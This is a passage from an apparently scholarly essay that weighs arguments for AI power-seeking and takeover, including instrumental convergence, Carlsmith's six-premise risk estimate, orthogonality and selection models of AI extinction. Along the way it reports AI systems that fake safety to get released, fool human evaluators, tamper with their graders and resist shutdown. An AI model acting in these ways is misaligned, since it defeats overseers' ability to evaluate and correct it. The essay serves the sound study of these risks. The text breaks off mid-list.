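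Gallow also distinguishes being more likely to do one thing than another from being likely to do it. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either. This distinction is a fair caution about the theorems, but the example is less reassuring when there are few options and the stakes are high. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

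Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow doesn't try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Tarsney's framework allows for this, since the drawbacks of getting power are part of the tree.

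When acts are long plans, Sia can be very likely to begin by gathering resources even if any two plans are equally likely to be better. Suppose 999 plans begin with gathering resources and one doesn't, and all of them leave equally little to chance. Sia is as likely to prefer the one plan to any given rival as the reverse, but there is a 99.9% probability that the plan it likes best is among the 999. This is the ten-prize game on a larger scale, and it suggests that Gallow's third bias could be quite strong in practice. The tendency to gather resources would be weaker if doing so made the consequences less predictable, because the first bias would then favour the plan that doesn't begin that way.

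Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival mainly because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's argument, an agent that survives and does nothing gets the same lottery as one that dies. In Gallow's model, these are different worlds with independent values, so one act's lotteries never include another's. This allows for agents that dislike seizing power, but independence is a strong assumption. An agent that wants a library will probably value two worlds with the same library about equally, even if it acted differently in each. Tarsney's description fits better the more an agent's values depend on the final result.

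*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges even the bias towards keeping one's desires. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. A student who stops wanting to be a doctor and leaves medical school isn't being irrational. This may be right about what rationality requires in general. But Gallow's Sia uses its present desires to compare whole futures before it decides whether to change those desires, and an AI that works this way would have the bias whether or not rationality requires it.

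### Does ignorance justify symmetry?

Both frameworks treat the agent's goals as random, on the assumption that we know nothing about them. Gallow mentions the objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any one of the other things it could want. The orthogonality thesis doesn't refute this objection, since it is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

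Ignorance also doesn't determine a unique symmetric distribution. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord (a straight line between two points on a circle) is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Probabilities similarly depend on how we list the outcomes. In the Dreamland example, replacing one way of doing nothing with ten made doing nothing the most likely choice.

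*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) uses evidence from neural networks against this style of reasoning. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 additions of four-digit numbers. There are a hundred million possible pairs, and almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets nearly all the others wrong. If training picked a function at random from those that fit, the network would almost certainly be useless on new sums, but it learned to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks exist by deliberately producing some that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids these networks, even though they are often close to the good ones it finds.

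This is strong evidence that training doesn't choose at random among everything that fits the data, though Krakovna and Kramar assume it chooses goals that way. They also assume that the agent, once in its new situation, can't reach any state it saw in training, but an AI in everyday use keeps meeting cases much like those it trained on.

But a network can generalise systematically and still learn the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Training might even favour dangerous goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that a system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn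 high rewards, which would reinforce those goals. If so, a symmetric distribution would underestimate the danger.

A commenter on the forum post defends counting. The commenter argues that although we may not know the right way to measure the space of goals, friendly goals are a tiny part of it on almost any measure, unless we build a lot of specific information into the measure. The reply is that DNA sequences that produce legs are also rare among the possible sequences for an organism as intelligent as a mouse, yet evolution readily produced legs. As with working programs, rarity matters little if the process selects for the result, but it remains unclear how well developers can select for goals.

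Thorstad takes Gallow's results to mean that an argument for power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about how a system learns and what it trains on. Tarsney doesn't claim otherwise, gives no argument that the goals of real AIs will be close to random, and says these systems might be predictably disinclined to seek power.

The results can still supply part of an estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training leaves an AI's goals effectively random with respect to controlling the world, and a 95% chance that such an AI would take near-absolute power if it could. Then an AI with the opportunity has a 9.5% chance of taking power for this reason alone, and goals that training actively selects for could add to that. The framework can help estimate the 95% once someone has chosen a distribution over goals and estimated the downsides of trying to take power, but estimating the 10% requires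 studying what training does.

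## The premises between seeking power and taking over

An AI that seeks power may get none, or far too little to take over the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the steps between seeking power and taking over as six premises about what will happen by 2070, and gave each a probability.

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using models of the world accurate enough to show what the systems would gain from having power over humans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system need not be a strong AI, since it may excel at only a few tasks. It also need not maximise expected utility, which Carlsmith wanted to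 avoid assuming, so the failure of the coherence arguments does not undermine his argument.

The short names in the table come from Thorstad. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Kind | What a proof would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | Empirical | One working example |
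| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | Empirical | Evidence about what they are useful for and what the alternatives cost |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Mostly empirical, partly mathematical | A definition of power-seeking, and a minimum cost of avoiding it that holds for every usable method |
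| Power-seeking: some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Empirical | Knowledge of how particular systems behave in the situations they will meet |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Conceptual and empirical | A definition of disempowerment, and an accurate model of the contest between humans and AI |
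| Catastrophe: this is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% | Conceptual and moral | A theory of what makes a future good |

Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad calls a leading formulation, therefore gave a risk of about 5%. This is far from a proof, though Carlsmith calls it "disturbingly substantive". In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He treats all these numbers as rough. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and someone who now treats the first two premises as settled would get about 10% from his original figures for the other four.

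Mathematics alone could not settle any of the six premises. Alignment difficulty comes closest, because a theorem could show that some precisely stated task, such as finding a network that never seeks power on any input, takes more computation than anyone could carry out. But Carlsmith's premise covers only the inputs a system would actually receive. An AI that would seize power if given the codes to a nuclear arsenal is still aligned in this practical sense if it never receives them. A theorem about the worst case would not settle whether practical alignment is hard, much as the theorem about learning human behaviour did not settle whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

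The catastrophe premise is needed only to show that a takeover would be terrible, not that it will happen. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, provided humans choose it knowingly.

### How far an agent will go

Carlsmith's premises about alignment and power-seeking rely on instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad points out that the word "implying" hides an inference, and that an argument for catastrophe needs something stronger still. He separates three claims, which for power come to this:

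- Goal realisation: power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they will probably pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity loses its own power permanently and catastrophically.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them, so goal realisation doesn't establish goal pursuit. Goal pursuit doesn't establish the third claim either. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world, partly because ruling it doesn't appeal to them.

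Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that a misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. This goes directly from the first claim to the third. The inference is more plausible if "misaligned" already means that the AI lacks anything like Thorstad's scruples, but then someone has to show that AI systems will be that misaligned.

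The best reply to the bank robbery example is that Thorstad's scruples came from human evolution and a human upbringing, and an AI may have neither. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* suggests that if we know nothing about an AI's values, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power for its own sake than to like it. Suppose power is worth 5 to an agent as a means, and the agent's feelings about seeking it are equally likely to add −20, −3, 3 or 20. The totals are −15, 2, 8 and 25, so three agents in four seek power, compared with two in four if power were useless. Scruples still stop some agents, but the usefulness of power makes agents more likely to seek it. An AI with a good chance of near-absolute power would also have much less to fear than an ordinary robber, who has to worry about the police.

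This is a good reply if we really are ignorant. But companies train their models to refuse to hurt people, so a model seems more likely to dislike seizing power than to like it, and the −20 should perhaps get more weight than the 20. How much more depends on how well the training works, which is the subject of the alignment premise.

### Any goal with any intelligence

Defenders of the argument cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out for itself that it shouldn't disempower anyone. The thesis holds that nearly any final goal could in principle go with nearly any level of intelligence. For example, an artificial mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

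Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, such as a very simple system that can't hold a very complex goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't require that morality be subjective. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Carlsmith's example is a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, and won't convince it that it should win.

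Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that, for any goal that is feasible to pursue and any level of intelligence, an agent of that intelligence could exist and pursue that goal. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or more complicated than the goal requires. Suppose aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made. We could work out how to make a great many without special trouble, and we would remember to eat and do useful research along the way. According to the strong form, an agent that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as we would be for the money. Neither form covers impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

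The strong form of the orthogonality thesis is about how complicated the finished agent has to be. Finding that agent by training is a different problem, so the thesis doesn't imply that AIs with different goals are equally easy to build, although people sometimes read it that way. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. Yudkowsky says the thesis is about which designs are possible, not which ones researchers will want to build. The thesis also implies that a kind superintelligence is possible.

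Orthogonality supports the first of the four claims that "strong AI would take over" can mean, that some possible strong AI would. It also refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees good behaviour. But it assigns no probability to any goal, and as Carlsmith notes, it is compatible with a strong correlation between intelligence and certain goals in practice. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* shows how easily an argument can move from what goals are possible to what goals are likely. Stuart Armstrong set out to show that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, and then described his thesis as the claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's goals. A reader could easily take this to mean that an intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal.

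Critics of orthogonality often attack a stronger claim than Bostrom's. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses "strong" for the claim that nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in every environment, and "weak" for the claim that each is possible in some environment. Its counterexamples affect only the strong claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and concludes that the scenario of an AI turning the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic. The argument about values may be true of organisms, but an artificial system that didn't evolve could be an exception, and one exception is enough for the weak form. If the same were true of trained networks, it would be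 important evidence about which goals training produces, and it would be compatible with orthogonality.

### What training has produced so far

The evidence that alignment is difficult comes mainly from two kinds of failure. In *reward misspecification*, developers reward something other than what they want. Thorstad mentions an agent whose reward depended on having few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head, so that it saw none, and stopped watering. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct but the agent learns a different goal that worked equally well in training, like the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Another agent, which researchers trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests where keys were plentiful.

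Thorstad accepts that both failures happen but doubts they will ever be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. Misspecification is a serious danger if developers have to write an AI's goal as a crude formula, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos. But language models can already interpret a great deal of what people mean, so they are less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. Misgeneralisation should become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would hoard keys and ignore the chests, the reply gave reasons why that would be a mistake.

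But a model can explain an error and still make it. In Arghal and colleagues' 2026 experiment, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a key it didn't need, which is much the same mistake as the agent with the chests made. This shows that training on a vast amount of text doesn't eliminate such mistakes, though the model is fairly small and the result doesn't show that training gave it a lasting desire for keys. Misspecification can also affect systems that understand their instructions. In the experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems more convincing without making them right more often, because it rewarded them for sounding right.

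These results support the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but not yet the claim that it will produce an AI willing to disempower humanity. Misalignment can be slight. Thorstad's example is an AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. He also describes two much worse kinds. In one, the AI treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it is. In the other, it may treat disempowerment as very bad but values something else so much that the gains outweigh it.

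Suppose an AI gives a value of 1 to each house it builds and −1 billion to disempowering humanity. With humans in charge, it can build a million houses. If controlling the planet would let it build 10 billion, taking control is worth 9 billion after the penalty, which is still far more than a million, so the penalty doesn't deter it. If the AI stops caring about houses after the first million, it gains nothing by taking control, and even a tiny penalty is enough. So the same mistake in setting the penalty can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the goal has a limit. The tomato and key experiments can't show whether a strong AI's goals will have such a limit.

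Carlsmith puts alignment difficulty at 40% because he has doubts on both sides. He thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. A system could pass those tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it cares about being released and nobody catches it. But a company might release a very profitable system knowing it could be unsafe, particularly if competitors are about to do the same.

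### What counts as a takeover

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the term "AI takeover" for cases in which AI systems themselves seize power and thereby disempower humanity. This excludes a group of people who use AI to seize power for themselves, and a world that has simply become too complicated for anyone to steer. Bales then distinguishes three ways in which humanity could be disempowered:

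- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the players too, but they agreed to it and it is for their benefit.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food and shelter.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity has no influence on the decisions that shape civilisation.

People who live comfortably under AI systems that never consult them about anything important would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Disenfranchisement is the closest of the three to a loss of control over the future, and we can define it exactly using Tarsney's idea that power is the ability to change the probabilities of outcomes.

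One definition of takeover starts with a list of large outcomes that matter, such as whether the Earth is habitable for humans in a thousand years. Human influence over an outcome is the difference between the highest and lowest probability that humans could give it by any plan open to them, even one that needs everybody's cooperation. If they could make a habitable Earth anything from 10% to 90% likely, their influence over that outcome is 80 percentage points. A takeover has happened when, because of what AI systems did to gain power, human influence over every outcome on the list is below one percentage point.

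If the outcomes are far enough in the future, this definition also ensures that the loss is permanent, because a workable plan for regaining control would count as influence. A computer worm that nobody can remove is not a takeover if people can still shape the future. It also isn't a takeover if humans could switch the systems off but never will because hospitals depend on them. Someone who considers that a takeover could change the definition to count only the plans that people might realistically carry out. Whether a scenario is a takeover also depends on which outcomes are on the list. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. This is a takeover if the list includes the fate of the Milky Way, but not if it covers only the Earth.

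### When one agent's power reduces another's

Tarsney measures an agent's power by what it can bring about given how others are actually disposed to behave, so an AI could become very powerful in this sense without any takeover. When easy-going friends order a pizza, for example, they all have absolute power over the choice at the same time.

Now suppose that Ann insists on mushrooms and has a 99% chance of getting them whatever Ben does. Ben then has at most a 1% chance of a pizza without mushrooms. More generally, if one agent will make an outcome at least p likely whatever anyone else does, nobody else can prevent it with a probability above 1 − p. Power is then rivalrous, meaning that one agent has it only if the other lacks it. Ann and Ben don't conflict if each can order a pizza, or if Ann is happy to let Ben choose.

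An AI that could bring about any outcome but always did what humans decided would therefore leave human influence intact. Bales notes that some philosophers would still call this domination, because they think the ability to control people is enough. The arrangement would also be precarious, since it would last only as long as the AI kept deferring to humans.

According to Bales, a related mistake is to argue that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it. This assumes that one party's gain in power is another's loss, which is true of illegitimate power *over* someone. But instrumental convergence is about the power *to* do things, and a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gives other people more of this power too. The argument is incomplete without a reason why AI systems with goals would take power from humans.

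A power-seeking AI might take over to use human labour or to stop humans from switching it off. It would have to be strong enough to control people, but not so strong that it had nothing to gain from their work and nothing to fear from their resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and says it might not exist. Force would also have to work better than trade. Countries often trade with their neighbours instead of invading them because war is expensive and can fail, and an AI that attacked humans would have to expect them to retaliate, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

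The other reason is that AI systems might take resources that people need. This depends mostly on how broad the AI's goals are. A system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs very little, but one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more. The risk doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because an AI can use up land and energy without caring what humans do. Trade offers less protection here, since an AI that doesn't need human labour and doesn't fear retaliation has little reason to trade.

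Bales concludes that humans would probably lose power if AI systems were as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine them, far more capable than people and with unlimited ambitions, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative. Carlsmith sees a wide gap between his fourth and fifth premises. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. Societies can survive damage on that scale and respond to it, though he thinks things would look dire by then.

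### Objections to multiplying

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities is correct only if each was really estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold, which Carlsmith admits is hard to imagine properly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is in general hard to control. If it is, the premises about alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%. If it isn't, they have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, which are Carlsmith's figures. Multiplying these averages gives 10%, but this is too low, because each true premise is evidence that AI is hard to control and so makes the next one more likely. The correct probability that all three are true is ½ × 0.441 + ½ × 0.004, or about 22%. With Carlsmith's other three numbers unchanged, the total is 11% instead of 5%.

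The number of premises can also affect the answer. Most people hesitate to give any premise a probability of 99%, so a twenty-step argument will usually produce a tiny total probability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Adding that claim to Carlsmith's list at 90% would reduce his 5.1% to 4.6%, even for a reader who had already assumed it. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doesn't think this proves much, since he was already used to the longer version. In an online discussion of the draft report, he replied that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold.

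The total is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. Somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases. Rob Bensinger objected in a comment on the draft that this still left Carlsmith about 95% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares praised the report's reasoning but called 5% much too low.

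One can also reverse Carlsmith's method and list what has to go right for humans to keep control. Suppose that developers must learn to instil the right goals, test for the wrong ones, hold back systems that fail the tests, and persuade every competitor to do the same. If each of these has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, then the probability of all four is about 41%, and the risk is at least 59%. The arithmetic is as sound as Carlsmith's, but the conclusion depends on all four conditions being necessary. If AI systems turn out to have harmless goals by default, for example, the tests may not matter. To get a risk close to 100%, one would have to show that the conditions are necessary and that at least one of them is almost certain to fail.

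## Arguments that catastrophe is certain if strong AI is built

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, argues that human survival would require an AI to keep the right goals forever. He believes no AI can do this, even if developers give it exactly the right goals, because evolution will act on its parts. Remmelt Ellen, who has presented the argument to AI safety researchers, concludes that such an AI would necessarily cause the extinction of all humans. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which is named after the theory, it is "impossible in principle" to build a system of this kind that is compatible with biological life.

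The argument covers only a machine ecosystem that sustains itself without people, running the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply its spare parts, and that continues to learn and rebuild itself. This is a narrower category than strong AI, so the exam machine that a company deletes after an hour is not a counterexample.

### Nine steps to extinction

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* lays out the argument in nine steps, which in slightly shortened form are:

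1. No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that modifies itself, even just by repair, has effects it can't foresee.
3. Some of its new subsystems will therefore act in more growth-oriented ways than it intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours these subsystems over ones that serve the original goals.
5. The control needed to resist this is strictly greater than the control available to any system of any type.
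6. Growth-oriented subsystems therefore replace the others over time.
7. The physical needs of silicon-based machines and carbon-based life are fundamentally incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over life.
9. So the machines will eventually expand until they have destroyed all biological life.

The post takes no position on whether the argument is true and defends it only as plausible.

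An AI system can grow without having growth as a goal. Suppose a faulty update makes a few robots in a warehouse fleet of a million order more spare parts than they need. Those robots last longer, and if new robots get their software from the longest-lasting machines, the fault spreads without anyone planning it.

Steps 1 and 2 are probably true of every physical system, but they don't prove that a system can't be controlled, because people can control a system they can't predict if they can correct errors before they get too large. The post contrasts a gas in a closed container, where a model's errors average out, with three bodies orbiting one another, where tiny errors grow exponentially. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits near a point in space where small drifts also grow exponentially, but its operators keep it there by measuring its position and firing its thrusters every few weeks.

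Step 3 is very likely, given enough parts and enough time. But the AI may suppress the growth-oriented parts as they appear, the way an immune system suppresses most cancerous cells. The post treats whether an AI would do this better or worse than the immune system as a question of likelihood, and does not try to answer it.

In support of step 7, the post mentions that making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. This shows that people can't live in the conditions where wafers are made, but chip factories operate near cities, and the finished chips work in people's pockets. The needs of machines and people conflict across the whole Earth only if the machines never stop expanding. The post responds to the suggestion that machines might leave some of the biosphere alone by placing the burden of proof on the sceptic. This may be fair when discussing what is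 plausible, but anyone who says that coexistence is impossible in principle has to rule out every exception.

### More control than anyone can have

Ellen agrees that step 5 is the main crux, but writes that proving it is beyond the scope of the post. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that unfamiliar proofs are hard to recognise and asked for patience, but didn't provide a link.

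Saying that one amount of control is strictly greater than another requires a scale for measuring both, and the nine steps don't define one. Ellen expects a gap because a control system can respond only to what it detects and models, while selection works through every physical effect that helps a part to persist. Selection surely works through more effects than the system can respond to, but most of the effects the system misses may be harmless. Step 5 needs the stronger claim that some harmful effect will always escape correction and spread faster than anyone can stop it. That depends on the rates of spread and correction, which could differ from one machine to another.

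*Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for collaborators from the theory's developers, says that nobody has constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves the point from empirically sound premises. Landry had written out the reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and specialised language that other researchers could not readily check. The developers planned to build a simple model with the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which the AI would be represented by a function that scrambles its input as a cryptographic hash does, so that changing one bit of the input changes about half the output unpredictably. They would then ask whether a control system could still keep the AI's output within a desired set.

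Such a theorem may well be provable for a sufficiently thorough scrambler. Applying it to a real AI would require a bridge premise that the AI's effects on the world are scrambled to a similar degree, and engineers have good reasons to avoid designs like that. The proposal also leaves the step from uncontrollable effects to extinction for later work, and it does not seem to have led to a published theorem. Landry's supporters cite existing limits on control, such as Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs, but none of these results is about extinction.

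### Objections and replies

Selection requires variation, and computers can copy data extremely accurately. Suppose an AI stores 41 copies of its program, compares them every day and restores each bit to the majority value. Even if each copy of a bit had an independent 1% chance of flipping between checks, a program of ten trillion bits would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of any uncorrected error in a billion years.

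Ellen replies that error correction works for flipped bits but not for computer viruses, the mistakes of neural networks or the combined effects of thousands of factories, where there is no stored right answer to compare with. The AI also has to keep learning, so its program can't stay the same. And a system that removes every harmful variant it can detect leaves the ones it can't, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. These are good reasons to think error correction might fail, but to prove that it must, Ellen would have to rule out, for example, an AI that keeps one unchanging part to check all the others.

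An AI clever enough to run a planet might notice the problem and try to avoid it. One critic suggested that it could move to a biological substrate or do most of its computing on other planets. Ellen answers that an AI on a fully biological substrate would no longer be artificial, so the theory wouldn't apply to it. This protects the theory by narrowing it, but the AI could still avoid the problem by changing substrate. Ellen also says that some machines would stay behind if the AI moved to other planets, because leaving uses resources and selection favours machines that keep them. But this assumes that the AI can't control its own machines, which is step 5 of the argument.

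The AI could also shut itself down. A commenter on the nine-step post compares it to a villager bitten by a werewolf who kills himself before the full moon to protect his neighbours. A defender of the theory replied that an AI which worked out that staying aligned was impossible might stop caring about people and pursue something else. That could happen, but the theory is supposed to apply even to an AI that starts out aligned, so showing that extinction is necessary requires showing that no such AI would ever shut itself down in time.

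An AI doesn't have to be kind to restrain itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which can gain power only by switching on "offspring" AIs that specialise in gaining it. If humans can't control their AI, the paperclip maker can't control its offspring either, so under a wide set of circumstances it leaves them switched off. The paper doesn't claim that this rules out the destruction of humanity.

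Another commenter suspected that the result holds only over infinite time, in which everything possible happens. Landry's supporters deny relying on this. Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years, because machines can reuse existing software and reproduce much faster than animals. That is soon enough to matter if correct, but the nine steps contain no rates from which to derive it.

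### What selection theorems need

Theorems about selection need more assumptions than one might expect from step 4, which sounds like a truism. The biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem is that, without mutation, average fitness (the rate of reproduction) rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. If half a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation averages 2.5. Mutation adds the average change in fitness from parent to offspring, which is usually negative, so average fitness can fall.

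Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models evolution in which AIs design their successors instead of mutating at random. Average fitness can then fall to zero, for instance if each generation designs a worse one. Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Humans set fitness in this model by deciding which AIs get computing power. If deceiving the evaluators adds to the resources an AI gets for its real abilities, evolution selects for both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement.

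Landry's machines no longer need humans to give them anything. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study how much that matters. In their model, copies of an AI either spend some of their resources on helping humans ("aligned") or spend everything on reproducing. The copies share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all, and humans then tend to restore the aligned ones. If humans give no other rewards, selection favours this share of aligned behaviour, or the nearest value between 0 and 1:

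p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(a/h)/r, where r = 2s − 1

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and use, and c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. Humans restore an aligned copy with probability s, which must be above ½, and a selfish copy with probability 1 − s. The ratio a/h is the AI's ability to restore itself relative to the humans' ability to restore it.

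Suppose p is 2%, c is 5% and s is 90%. If the AI can't restore itself, selection favours about 28% aligned behaviour. The share falls to about 16% if the AI has a tenth of the humans' capacity, and to zero if it has more than roughly 23%. This supports Landry's worry about self-sufficient machines. But selection doesn't always work against helping people. If humans also reward the copies they judge to be aligned, with at least 6.25% of a copy's normal resources, the favoured share is 100%, however well the AI can restore itself.

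Partial alignment may not be enough. If aligned and selfish copies affect human numbers equally strongly, an AI population that is 28% aligned does more harm than good. Lo and Zhao find that humans can die out when AI can expand without them and alignment has eroded. When AI can't restore itself, their assumptions imply that it can't drive human numbers to zero, because it declines along with them. These results depend on a simplified equation for human growth, but the model does make the conditions for extinction explicit.

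### Hendrycks on natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on silicon having different needs. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, since companies will adapt them to different jobs, build new ones from old ones and copy the most successful. He argues that competition will then favour selfish AIs, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not. For example, an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally outperform one with the rule "don't break the law", because it has more options.

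The argument is about what is likely, although the title is unqualified. Selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development and tends to produce selfishness, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Hendrycks says no path to safety is guaranteed, but recommends combining several imperfect measures, such as better training objectives, inspection of an AI's internal workings, and regulation. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition.

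Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs may meet the three minimal conditions but argue that meeting them shows little, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Whereas wild animals mostly inherit small random changes from their parents, AI developers make large deliberate changes, borrow ideas from competitors, and choose which systems to keep. AI development is therefore closer to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

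The comparison with domestication is a good reason not to infer selfishness from competition alone. But breeders can select only for traits they can see, and AI systems, unlike sheep, can study whoever is selecting them. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. If people copy the systems that best fool their evaluators, they will unintentionally breed for deception.

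### If anyone builds it

The central claim of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI. A superintelligence exceeds humans at almost every mental task, so it is much more capable than strong AI has to be. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that anyone will build one, or that every possible superintelligence would kill us. They call for an international ban on building one.

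Yudkowsky and Soares mean it literally when they say that strong AI will lead to catastrophe. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which is easy even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They are very confident, but they don't offer a proof. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky described problems that people were not on course to solve in practice, in time, on the first critical try. He said he was not claiming that the problems were impossible to solve in principle, though Landry's supporters do make that claim.

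The book's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers grow AIs by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and don't understand the result.
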